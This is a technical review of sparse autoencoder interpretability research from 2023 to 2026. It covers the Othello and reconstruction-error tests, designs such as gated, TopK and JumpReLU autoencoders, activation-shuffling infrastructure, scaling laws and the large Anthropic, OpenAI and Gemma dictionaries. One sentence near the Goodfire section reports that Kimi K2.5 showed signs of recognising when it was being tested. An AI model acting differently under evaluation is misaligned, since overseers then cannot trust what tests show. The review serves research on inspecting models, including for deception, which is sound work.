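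The author did not expect to find anything alarming inside GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Studying it would help researchers understand how such models work and rule out mistaken theories about them. Researchers might also notice if a later kind of AI worked in a fundamentally different way, which would warn them that existing safety methods could fail. These are good reasons for a large experiment, since even a negative result would be valuable.

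Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress update on 19 April 2024 that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team did not argue for scaling at any length, but it did explain why the basic science was difficult. Experiments on language models are slow, and there is no known right answer to compare the results with. The team had tried to get around this by using simpler models, including the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, but found that network "too toy" to stand in for a language model. It considered automated interpretability a useful addition to the metrics L0 and loss recovered, but warned that automated interpretability might introduce systematic biases.

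Six months after Anthropic's statement, then, another leading laboratory was scaling the method while treating its scientific basis as unfinished.

### Results from deeper models

By April 2024, Anthropic had trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on several small models with the same improved recipe. On the MLP layer of a one-layer model, loss recovered was 96.4 percent, with about 39 features active on each token. On an MLP layer of a four-layer model, it was 92.9 percent, with about 70 active. The unrecovered share almost doubled, from 3.6 to 7.1 percent, even though almost twice as many features were active on each token. The comparison is rough because loss recovered depends on how much each layer contributes, but it suggests that the method carries over to a deeper model and works less well there.

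The same group had increased dictionaries to several million features, and the training loss had kept falling. It could also use small runs to predict the best dictionary size and training time for large ones. This was good evidence that the loss would keep falling with scale. However, the group warned that the link between a lower loss and more useful features was imperfect and might break down at sufficient scale.

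Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model responds to the features that an autoencoder finds in it. He took an autoencoder trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model, set one feature's activation to zero or doubled it, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. He compared this with the effect of other changes of the same size to the residual stream. Some random directions may hardly matter to the model, so he also used stronger controls. The model responded to features significantly more than chance would predict. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, but they are more direct evidence on whether features reflect real structure in the model than an interpretability score is.

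The first evidence of practical use came from steering and from removing bias. In Google DeepMind's update, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tested steering on GPT-2 XL, an older open model from OpenAI. Earlier researchers had made the model's text angrier by adding a vector to its activations. Conmy and Nanda found that a single learned feature for anger did this better overall, but for steering text towards weddings, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the existing vector worked slightly worse than the vector itself.

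Anthropic's April update also describes *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues traced how features in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model combine to produce an output. They then used the features to repair a classifier that had learned to rely on an unintended signal. A person inspected the features the classifier used and removed the irrelevant ones. The classifier then no longer depended on the signal and still did its job. This is a practical use that depends on people being able to interpret the features, which they could not do with a list of neurons. Anthropic's reviewers were concerned that the circuits needed many features to perform well, which might mean that autoencoders give a sparse description of what a model represents but not of what it computes.

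### Missing board squares in an Othello model

*Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT* (Huben, March 2024) tested whether an autoencoder recovers features that researchers already know. The low count was a warning from one of the method's developers, since Huben had worked on the study by Cunningham and colleagues.

Huben trained a transformer with 25 million parameters to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. As Nanda had found with an earlier model, linear probes could read the state of the board from its activations. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's piece or hold the opponent's, which gives 192 properties. Huben scored a classifier by the probability that it gives a higher value to a random position with the property than to a random position without it. Guessing would score 0.5, while the probes scored above 0.9 for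 180 of the properties and failed only on the four central squares, which are never empty.

Huben then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the model's 512-dimensional residual stream. Only nine of the 180 properties had a learned feature that scored above 0.9, and all nine were about whether a square was empty. This is easier to work out than which player owns a piece, because a square is empty until someone plays there, whereas pieces change sides during the game. When Huben repeated the training from ten random starts, the autoencoders found features for much the same squares, near the centre and in the corners.

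Readers suggested several technical causes for the failure. The autoencoder used the same weights for its encoder and decoder, it had probably trained on too little data, and the Othello model made illegal predictions 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the original model. Huben tried separate weights and earlier layers, which raised the total from 9 to 33 of the 180. The poor Othello model doesn't explain the failure, because another team had independently trained autoencoders on the original, more accurate model and reported extremely similar results at the layer Huben first used.

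A deeper objection was that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning that researchers can't choose the concepts into which the model divides its world. A model that predicts legal moves may have little use for individual squares near the end of its computation. Someone who trained other autoencoders on the original model found more single-square features in its middle layers, and combinations of neighbouring squares in later ones.

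The training loss could also favour combinations even where the model represents squares separately. Suppose two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, often occur together. Representing them separately gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single learned feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only √2, about 1.41, to produce the same vector. If the two occur together often enough, adding a feature for the pair lowers the overall loss.

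Huben accepted that the autoencoder might have found a different but valid set of concepts. One of its features was active when the squares F2 to F6 all held white pieces, a pattern that is clear once someone notices it. He worried that an autoencoder can find many interpretable features in a model and still miss some of the concepts in it that people understand. Someone looking for deception needs the feature for deception, and other interpretable features are a poor substitute. The result comes from one small game-playing model, but it counts heavily against any plan that requires a complete list of features.

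### Reconstruction errors that matter more than random ones

Later in March, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) examined the information that autoencoders lose. Gurnee used autoencoders with an expansion factor of 32 on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. He first replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. He then replaced the activation with a random vector at the same distance from the original. If reconstruction errors were like random noise, both replacements would change the predictions by about the same amount.

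The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. The L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short, but this did not cause the gap, because shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token. It was much smaller for autoencoders trained on attention outputs, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

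Gurnee concluded that autoencoders make systematic errors and that reducing reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful to the model. If so, the falling loss curves were weaker evidence for scaling than they seemed.

He also listed reasons why the result might be less serious. The first was that some of each random error in the baseline might fall in dimensions the model ignores. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the rest, then on average half of a random error's squared length has no effect. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to squared length, so a random error would raise it about half as much as an equally long error confined to the dimensions in use. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require the model to ignore almost 80 percent of the dimensions.

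A reader offered a more favourable interpretation. Later layers may respond to the activation's components along particular feature directions and filter out small values as interference. A random error of length ε has a component of only about ε/√768, or 4 percent of its length, along any given direction, which may be too small to affect those layers. If the autoencoder gets one feature's strength wrong by ε, the whole error lies along that feature's direction. Large effects on the predictions would then suggest that the autoencoder had found the directions that matter. This fits Lindsey's finding that models respond strongly to learned features. Gurnee thought the argument made sense but did not fully match his data, since many reconstructions did no more damage than random errors while others did far more.

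Six months later, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed the problem he had warned of in March 2024 but showed that the baseline had exaggerated its size. The gap was generally smaller when measured against perturbations designed to account for the uneven spread of real activations. It nearly disappeared in one layer but not in others, and the paper does not explain why.

### Does the model use what the autoencoder finds?

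Lee Sharkey, who had led the first synthetic tests, said in later comments on the Conjecture report that he expected sparse autoencoders to be central to the field for the foreseeable future. But he thought they "probably don't learn the most functionally relevant features". An autoencoder learns to separate patterns in a model's activations, and some of those patterns may come from the text without playing any part in the model's computation. Sharkey also suspected that the learned features were too narrow, and pointed out that a list of features doesn't explain how they interact.

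In May 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, from Sharkey's new organization, Apollo Research, made the same criticism and tried a remedy. The researchers put the autoencoder's output back into the language model and trained the autoencoder to keep the model's final predictions the same, rather than to copy activations. Their autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance than standard ones did, with fewer features in total and fewer active on each input, and the features were no harder to interpret. This supports Sharkey's doubt, because it implies that standard autoencoders use some of their features for patterns that have little effect on the output. It also suggests that better training can correct part of the problem.

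Sharkey continued to build on the method. In *Sparsify* (2024), a research agenda from April, he proposed using autoencoders to break down whole networks, describe the parts automatically and eventually test models for dangerous behaviour. He admitted that the field had difficulty telling when an autoencoder was good. He wrote that the case for expecting sparse features to have short descriptions was "simply that it appears to work", together with a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features.

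One commenter worried that the agenda took too much for granted and offered a bet. He doubted that minor changes to autoencoders would yield short, understandable explanations that preserve performance equivalent to more than 75 percent of a component's training compute. He put the chance of fully explaining models this way at about 5 percent, unless AI first sped up the research enormously. He also argued that a complete explanation of a network probably can't be much smaller than the network itself. For a 10-terabyte model, the explanation would be as long as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*.

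Sharkey replied that imperfect methods often produce scientific progress if they are the best available, and that AI systems could do most of the reading. He also questioned whether every use requires a full explanation. To check a model for deception, researchers might need to find only the circuits responsible, which he assumed, for the sake of argument, made up 0.0001 percent of the network. Finding those circuits would be much easier than compiling the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had wanted, but it would not rule out deception circuits that nobody had found.

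### A larger experiment or a research programme

To justify a larger experiment, a laboratory needs a fair chance of success, a limited cost and a result that will be informative whether or not the experiment succeeds. The evidence of October 2023 met this standard. At least a few features had passed demanding tests, and larger dictionaries kept finding rarer features, so small experiments could not show what a large dictionary would contain. Cost was the safest question to leave open, because a laboratory could increase the dictionary size in steps and stop when the expense outgrew the results. Anthropic says it worked this way, and the OpenAI group settled its design in extensive small-scale tests before its largest run.

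A research programme commits people for years and keeps them from working on other approaches, so it needs evidence that the results will serve their purpose and a way to notice if they don't. In October 2023 the laboratories had little of either. Any of the large laboratories could have run both the Othello test and Gurnee's that autumn, since the first needed only a small model and 1,024 learned features, and the second used autoencoders that other researchers had already trained. Neither test would have been a reason to cancel the larger runs, but they would have shown earlier that "engineering rather than science" was too strong a description.

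Even the commenter who gave full success a 5 percent chance called this kind of interpretability a decent bet overall. His main objection was that many people overestimated the field's progress. A large enough potential benefit can justify including an unlikely approach among several, but it is a weaker argument for giving that approach most of a field's attention.

Tom Henighan of Anthropic defended a longer commitment in the April update by comparing superposition with caloric, the fluid that scientists once believed to be heat. Sadi Carnot used this mistaken theory in 1824 to analyse steam engines, and his conclusions held up after scientists abandoned it. Henighan thought experiments might well disprove the superposition hypothesis too, but hoped it would still be correct enough to produce practical gains in safety. The comparison is a good one, but engineers could check Carnot's conclusions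 against working engines. The closest practical tests of sparse autoencoders by the spring of 2024 were the repair of one classifier and a feature that made GPT-2 XL sound angry.

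## 2023 to 2024: the engineering that made large dictionaries possible

Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to run the language model over a large body of text and save its activations. Neighbouring tokens come from the same passage, so a batch of 4,096 activations in their original order would cover only about 16 passages of 250 tokens. Each training step would bias the autoencoder towards the topics of those few passages. Shuffling the activations prevents this and is easy as long as they fit in one machine's memory.

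### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Anthropic's activations soon became too large for one machine. The team's first solution, described in Anthropic's June 2024 engineering post, was quick to write. They generated one random ordering of the whole dataset and divided the output among K jobs. Every job read the entire dataset, kept the vectors in its share, and wrote them out. A larger dataset meant more reading for each job and also more jobs, since each job had limited memory. Total reading therefore grew roughly with the square of the dataset's size.

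By the time of the one-layer study, the team had 100 terabytes (TB) of activations, and shuffles that had once taken hours took days. The data consisted of 100 billion vectors of about a kilobyte each (512 neurons at two bytes per neuron). If each job can hold 100 gigabytes (GB), the method needs 1,000 jobs that each read all 100 TB, or 100,000 TB of reading in total.

The team replaced this method with a multi-pass shuffle adapted from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. In the first pass, with the same 100 GB of memory per job, 1,000 jobs each read a different 100 GB of the data, shuffle it in memory and write it out as 100 files of 1 GB. The first files from all the jobs form the first 1 TB of the final order, the second files form the next 1 TB, and so on. Each of these 100 groups is a random sample of the whole dataset, but vectors from the same job are still grouped together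 within it.

A group of 1 TB is too big to shuffle in memory, so the second pass treats each group as a separate dataset. Ten jobs each read 100 GB and again write 100 files, which leaves groups of 10 GB. The third pass shuffles each of these in memory. Every extra pass multiplies the amount of data that can be shuffled by 100. One pass can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1,000 TB, so 100 TB needs three. The jobs read the data three times, or 300 TB in total, which is less than a three-hundredth of what the old method would read under the same assumptions. Anthropic does not claim that the method is new.

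Researchers can also reduce the amount of data by choosing where in the model to collect it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. They collected data from the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because its vectors are smaller than those of an MLP layer.

### Collecting examples for millions of features

A trained dictionary is a list of unlabeled directions. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers read text on which it activates strongly, moderately and weakly. A single job could collect this text for a small dictionary. But with a million features and the 100 million tokens that Anthropic uses for this purpose, there are 10¹⁴ feature-token pairs, and saving an activation for each would take more space than the training data.

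The first pass divides both the tokens and the features among many jobs. For each of its features, a job keeps a fixed number of the most strongly activating tokens in its slice of the text, and ten times as many random tokens that activate the feature at all. A second pass merges these lists across slices. The random examples include weak activations, which the SoLU evaluation had missed.

A single token is hard to interpret without its surroundings, so the pipeline also computes how the feature responds to the tokens around each example. Anthropic first gave each job a group of features and let it fetch the activations it needed, but these were scattered across the whole dataset, so every job also had to read activations it didn't need. The team therefore added another pass, in which each job reads one slice of the dataset in its stored order and copies the activations needed for each group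 of features into a separate file. As with the shuffle, this worked better than looking for scattered records. A final pass over the features reads these files, computes the activations on the surrounding tokens and writes the data for a web page.

### Why features die, and how to keep them alive

When the ReLU sets a unit to zero, the unit receives no gradient, the signal used to adjust its weights during training. If this happens on every token in the data, the unit stays inactive. In large dictionaries, this can happen to most of the learned features.

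In a February 2024 update, Anthropic attributed the problem mainly to the L1 penalty. A feature begins with a random decoder direction, so activating it does little to improve the reconstruction but still adds to the penalty. Training therefore lowers the feature's encoder weights each time it activates, and the feature may stop activating before its decoder direction becomes useful.

The update also proposes an explanation for the shared encoder direction that puzzled Neel Nanda when he replicated the one-layer study. Some neurons barely respond to any text, so after the encoder subtracts b_d, each contributes nearly the same nonzero number on every token. Encoder weights of the opposite sign turn these constants into an extra negative bias, which helps keep a feature off. Training pushes all failing features towards these same weights, so their encoder directions become nearly identical.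 The shared direction would then be a meaningless by-product of training.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by resampling them, or resetting them at intervals during training. Anthropic next tried "ghost grads", an extra loss term that gives dead features a gradient so that they can recover. Ghost grads helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones. The team then discovered a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, but fixing it made the training loss worse. The team acknowledged that it did not understand well when or why the technique helped.

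By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped both remedies. The revised recipe in its April update initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature starts with the same encoder and decoder direction. The L1 penalty rises from zero over the first 5 percent of training, so features have time to become useful before it reaches full strength. Fewer than 1 percent of features were dead at the end of training. But when Templeton and colleagues used this recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, 65 percent of the features in their largest dictionary were dead.

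*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI, used the same starting weights and added an auxiliary loss. A feature counts as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million training tokens. The autoencoder first reconstructs an activation x as x̂, leaving the error e = x − x̂. It then uses the dead features with the highest inputs, typically 512 of them, to produce an estimate ê of that error. Training adds a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖², usually 1/32, to the main loss, so the dead features learn to represent what the other features miss. This requires about 10 percent more computation. Up to 90 percent of features died in tests without any remedy, while 7 percent were dead in the largest dictionary, which used both remedies and was trained on GPT-4's activations.

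| Dictionary | Learned features | Share dead | Living features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary was about half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more living features. The comparison is rough because the two dictionaries were trained on different models. The usual test can also mistake a rare feature for a dead one, because a feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 percent chance of not firing in a sample of that size. A feature that stays alive only because of an auxiliary loss may not represent anything a person would recognize.

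### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also distorts the features that survive. Suppose a feature's true strength is 2, the penalty coefficient λ is 1, and the autoencoder outputs f. The loss for this feature is

(2 − f)² + f

The correct answer, f = 2, gives a loss of 2. But the loss is lowest at f = 1.5, where the derivative 2f − 3 is zero and the loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Training therefore favours an output of 1.5 even though the autoencoder could reproduce the feature exactly. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

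Anthropic came to believe that shrinkage was one reason its autoencoders recovered less of the MLP layer's contribution than it had hoped. It tried replacing the penalty λf with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

where A and B are constants. For f near zero this rises with slope A, just like an L1 penalty, so it still discourages marginal activations. For large f it levels off, so there's no longer any reason to shrink a strong feature. The new autoencoders were better on L0 and loss recovered together, often by a wide margin. Unfortunately their features were much harder to interpret. Many fired on a large share of all text, in some cases more than 10 percent of tokens. The team varied both constants and the architecture, could not fix the problem, and put the idea aside.

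### Gated autoencoders

An encoder has to detect whether a feature is present and estimate how strong it is. The L1 penalty is useful for detection, because it keeps the number of active features low, but it biases the estimate. In April 2024 a Google DeepMind team separated the two tasks. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, defined the encoder as

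f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

The part in square brackets is the gate, which equals 1 for each feature where the inequality holds and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means that the gate is multiplied, entry by entry, by the estimated strengths on the right. Each row of W_mag is a rescaled row of W_gate, so gating adds only two parameters per feature.

The penalty applies only to the gate's positive values, before they are converted to ones. In the example above, it may still lower the gate's value from 2 to 1.5, but the gate stays open because 1.5 is greater than zero. The magnitude side has no penalty, so it can output the full 2.

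A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no gradient, so the team added a training task in which the gate's positive values alone must reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Because the copy is frozen, this task and the penalty can't distort the dictionary's directions, and results got worse when the team unfroze it. The task increases the computation per training step by 50 percent, so the team gave the standard autoencoders 50 percent more features to keep the comparison fair.

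Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the design on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. At many places in these models, the gated version needed about half as many active features to recover the same amount of loss, and shrinkage disappeared. Human raters scored 342 features from 0 to 2 without knowing which design each came from. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. They were therefore not noticeably worse, which had been the main worry after the tanh experiment.

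Removing shrinkage explained little of the gain. In another test, the team froze the directions of a trained standard autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. The outputs were no longer too small, but most of the gated version's advantage remained. The L1 penalty had apparently also led training to worse directions, which adjusting feature strengths afterward could not fix. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had earlier proposed correcting shrinkage by fine-tuning a trained autoencoder, but this result suggests that corrections made after training come too late.

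### TopK

OpenAI's solution removes the penalty altogether. In a TopK autoencoder, the encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f(x) = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

If four features have values of 3.0, 0.4, 2.1 and 0.2 and k is 2, the output is 3.0, 0, 2.1 and 0. The loss is the squared error plus an auxiliary term for dead features, so no sparsity penalty shrinks the two remaining values. The researcher also sets L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it, which makes dictionaries of different sizes much easier to compare.

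With 32,768 features on GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than the standard design at the same sparsity and about as well as gated autoencoders. Its advantage over the standard design grew with dictionary size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also compares how well short token patterns, extracted automatically from examples, match the features' activations. The share they matched was over 1.5 times as large for TopK as for the standard design, with only slightly more false matches. This suggests that TopK removes many weak activations unrelated to a feature's main meaning.

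The OpenAI group tested for shrinkage in a different way. It fixed which features were active on each token and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For standard autoencoders, these were higher on average than the encoder's own strengths, as expected if shrinkage occurs, but for TopK they weren't. As before, correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the designs.

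TopK uses exactly k features on every token, though some tokens presumably take more features to describe than others. The group thought this fixed number was probably suboptimal. In June 2024 Anthropic replicated the main comparison and found that gated and TopK autoencoders performed similarly, and both were significantly better than the standard design.

### JumpReLU

The Google DeepMind team's next design, described in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024), gives each feature its own threshold. Its activation function, JumpReLU, outputs z if z is above the feature's threshold θ and zero otherwise. Suppose an encoder produces 2.0 when a feature is present and 0.3 when interference makes it look slightly present. An ordinary ReLU passes both values, and lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false signal but reduces the true one to 1.7. JumpReLU with θ at 0.5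 keeps the true value at 2.0 and sets the false one to zero.

The loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active features (L0), so it penalizes L0 directly instead of using the L1 penalty as a substitute. Keeping a single feature of strength a at full strength adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds a², so the best rule is to keep the feature whenever a is above √λ. For example, with λ at 1, a feature of strength 2 stays at 2.

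The difficulty is training the threshold. A tiny change in θ usually leaves the count of active features on a given token the same, so the gradient is zero. The average count over many tokens does change smoothly, however, because raising θ a little switches off whatever share of the activations lies just above it. The team showed that the gradient of the average loss depends only on what happens at the threshold:

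(average harm to the reconstruction from dropping the feature there − λ) × density of values at the threshold

It estimates this from the values in each batch that fall within a narrow window around θ. The threshold rises if dropping the feature would increase reconstruction error by less than λ, and falls if it would increase it by more.

On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated autoencoders at the same sparsity, and as well as or slightly better than TopK. It needs no auxiliary loss and no search for the largest values, and few of its features died. Five raters judged 405 features and found all three designs about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU only a "mild improvement" and warn that nobody knew how well such ratings predict usefulness.

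TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders have a milder form of the problem seen with the tanh penalty. Both have more features that fire on over 10 percent of tokens than gated autoencoders do, and these features tend to be less interpretable. But they made up less than 0.06 percent of any dictionary in the study, or about 80 features out of 131,000, so a researcher can set them aside.

### Training an autoencoder across many machines

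With 16 million features instead of one million, the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues sketched in 2023 would have 320 billion parameters, or 640 GB at two bytes each, far more than one graphics card can hold. (The sketch assumed activations of 10,000 numbers, which is only an illustration here, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width.)

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes how the OpenAI group divided an autoencoder between machines by cutting its matrices into 512 parts, each with about 33,000 features. Laboratories often divide a large model by giving each machine a few of its layers, but an autoencoder has only two layers, too few for this to work. On every token, the parts have to exchange their largest values to find which k features are the largest overall. The group processed 131,072 tokens at a time, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier work, so that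 the time spent on communication mattered less.

Sparsity avoids most of the arithmetic. The encoder has to compute a value for all 16 million features, but the decoder needs only the directions of the k active ones, and nearly all the gradient calculations can skip the inactive features too. In theory, this makes training up to six times faster. The group found that, at the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than its own.

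### Planning a run with scaling laws

A laboratory can't try many settings for a run of this size, so both companies predicted good ones using scaling laws, a method borrowed from language model training. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to smaller runs, that relate computation, size and loss.

The computation needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. The same amount of computation can therefore train twice as many features for half as many steps. Anthropic first measured this trade-off on a four-layer model, and Templeton and colleagues repeated the measurement on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each amount of computation, they found the combination of features and steps with the lowest loss. That loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation multiplied it by about the same factor.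 The best numbers of features and steps both rose as power laws, features somewhat faster. The best learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell as computation increased. The team extrapolated these trends to choose the number of steps for its largest dictionary and a narrow range of learning rates to try.

The OpenAI group fitted a formula for GPT-4:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

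Here C is the computation used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4, and L is the fraction of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction doesn't capture. L is about 0.27 when C is one millionth and about 0.24 when C is one hundred-thousandth. Using ten times the computation reduces the part of L above 0.09 by only 18 percent, so halving that part takes nearly 4,000 times as much computation.

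According to the fit, no amount of computation would bring L below 0.09. The group had not expected such a floor. The floor suggested that activations may contain noise, or structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions. But the fit, a power law with a floor, covers only the range of the small runs and can't establish what would happen far beyond it.

The group also trained autoencoders until they stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so doubling the dictionary takes about 1.6 times the tokens and 3.1 times the computation. The group did not have enough computing power to train its largest dictionary this far. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and each increase in dictionary size reduced the error less.

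### Why a lower loss can mislead

Researchers can use scaling laws to optimize whatever metric they choose. Anthropic wrote that its April recipe focused on lowering the loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". Templeton and colleagues found that, at their chosen penalty coefficient, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that this was the best loss to use.

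Loss is a particularly poor guide for comparing dictionaries of different sizes. With 32 active features per token, each doubling of the dictionary lets the choice of active features carry about 32 more bits, so a larger dictionary can reconstruct better without having found better concepts. The OpenAI group described the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token. Such a dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having a direction for each one, but it would only be a list of activations. For this reason, the group called searching for the lowest loss at a given budget "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, although it also used the method.

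Two dictionaries can also have nearly the same loss but differ in ways that matter for interpretation. Anthropic found that halving the number of features and training twice as long sometimes changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1 percent but reduced the number of active features per token by 30 percent.

The OpenAI group therefore checked its dictionaries with other measures. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all of them, which is evidence in favour of scaling. Allowing more active features made features harder to describe with simple token patterns, but it improved the match with concepts the group had picked in advance and gave each feature a narrower effect on the model's output. No setting was best for everything, so the choice depends on what the dictionary is for.

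### The same work at a trillion parameters

By 2026 the largest open models had over a trillion parameters, and collecting activations had again become a bottleneck. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a report on its own work that, like Anthropic's 2024 post, was partly meant to attract engineers. It describes how Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token, compared with one kilobyte per token for Anthropic's one-layer model.

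Goodfire built on SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models at high speed. SGLang combines tokens from unrelated texts into one batch, cuts long texts into chunks, and in Goodfire's setup split each layer's work among eight graphics cards. This makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. The engineers simplified the task by using only text prepared in advance. A model can process many tokens of such text at once, but it has to generate new text one token at a time. They copied the residual stream right after the MLP layer's output was added to it, when the eight cards had already combined their partial results and the vector was complete.

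The program makes a quick copy of the vectors in a reserved part of the graphics card's memory, because saving them directly to disk would have stalled the model. While the program continues, one background process moves the copy to the computer's main memory, and another splits the batch into its original texts, records each token's position and writes the result to disk.

With this system, eight cards processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such groups processed 3 billion tokens in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware, which makes the system up to 28 times faster. Goodfire also writes that the work would have taken over a year at 100 tokens per second, but that comparison is less fair, and the actual figure is 347 days.

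Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and used its features to change the model's reasoning as it ran. The post doesn't report how many features the autoencoder has, how many died or how well it reconstructs activations. Goodfire trained it on 3 billion tokens, compared with the 40 billion OpenAI used for its GPT-4 autoencoder in 2024, and calls the run an initial pass. The run is good evidence that the data collection works at this scale, but it provides little information about the dictionary's quality.

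Goodfire had earlier trained autoencoders on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and described the work in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. *vLLM Lens*, which presents a similar tool, also reports that existing interpretability software could not handle models this large. As a reason to study them, it cites researchers who found signs that Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, could tell when it was being tested, and who had not seen this in smaller models.

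The models have kept growing. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, reports that most of the group's software already suited K2.5, but that K3 departs from convention in several places. Software that copies activations depends on such internal details, so engineers may have to rebuild parts of it when the architecture changes, even if the parameter count stays the same.

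## 2024: what the large dictionaries found and missed

Between May and August 2024, three laboratories published dictionaries for models much larger than those in the early tests. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. In June, OpenAI's interpretability group described its GPT-4 autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In August, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*.

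### The three runs

Anthropic and OpenAI each studied one layer of a proprietary model. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. The OpenAI group chose a layer five-sixths of the way through because they wanted one near the end that had not yet specialized in predicting the next token.

Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on every layer of two open models, because tracing a computation through a model requires dictionaries at many layers. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders. Each comes in several versions with different levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000.

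| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters |
| Place in the model | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | Attention, MLP and residual stream at every layer of the two smaller models; three layers of the largest |
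| Learned features | 1.0, 4.2 and 34 million | 16 million | 16,384 to 1.0 million per dictionary, over 30 million in total |
| Training tokens | Not stated | 40 billion | 4 to 16 billion per dictionary |
| Computation | Not stated | Not stated | About 15% of the training of Gemma 2 9B |
| Stored activations | Not stated | Not stated | About 20 pebibytes |

Gemma Scope's 30 million features come from hundreds of separate dictionaries, and many of the features probably overlap. The total is therefore not comparable to the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

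### Costs compared with the fears of 2022

Only Google DeepMind published enough figures to test the early estimates. Elhage and colleagues had expected a matrix of activations with roughly millions of columns and billions of rows, or at least 10¹⁵ numbers. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind saved 20 pebibytes of activations at four bytes per number, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ numbers. The data therefore reached the scale that had seemed discouraging, and a well-equipped laboratory could handle it.

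Activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes. Storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them with the language model. Reading the data fast enough was also a problem, because a single training job could need more than a gibibyte per second. The team set up servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to many jobs.

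The dictionaries were still far smaller than the 2022 estimate. A dictionary a thousand times as wide as a layer of a million neurons would have had about 2 × 10¹⁵ parameters, while all of Gemma Scope has hundreds of billions. Its two standard dictionary sizes are about 7 and 28 times as wide as the smallest model's residual stream, which has 2,304 numbers.

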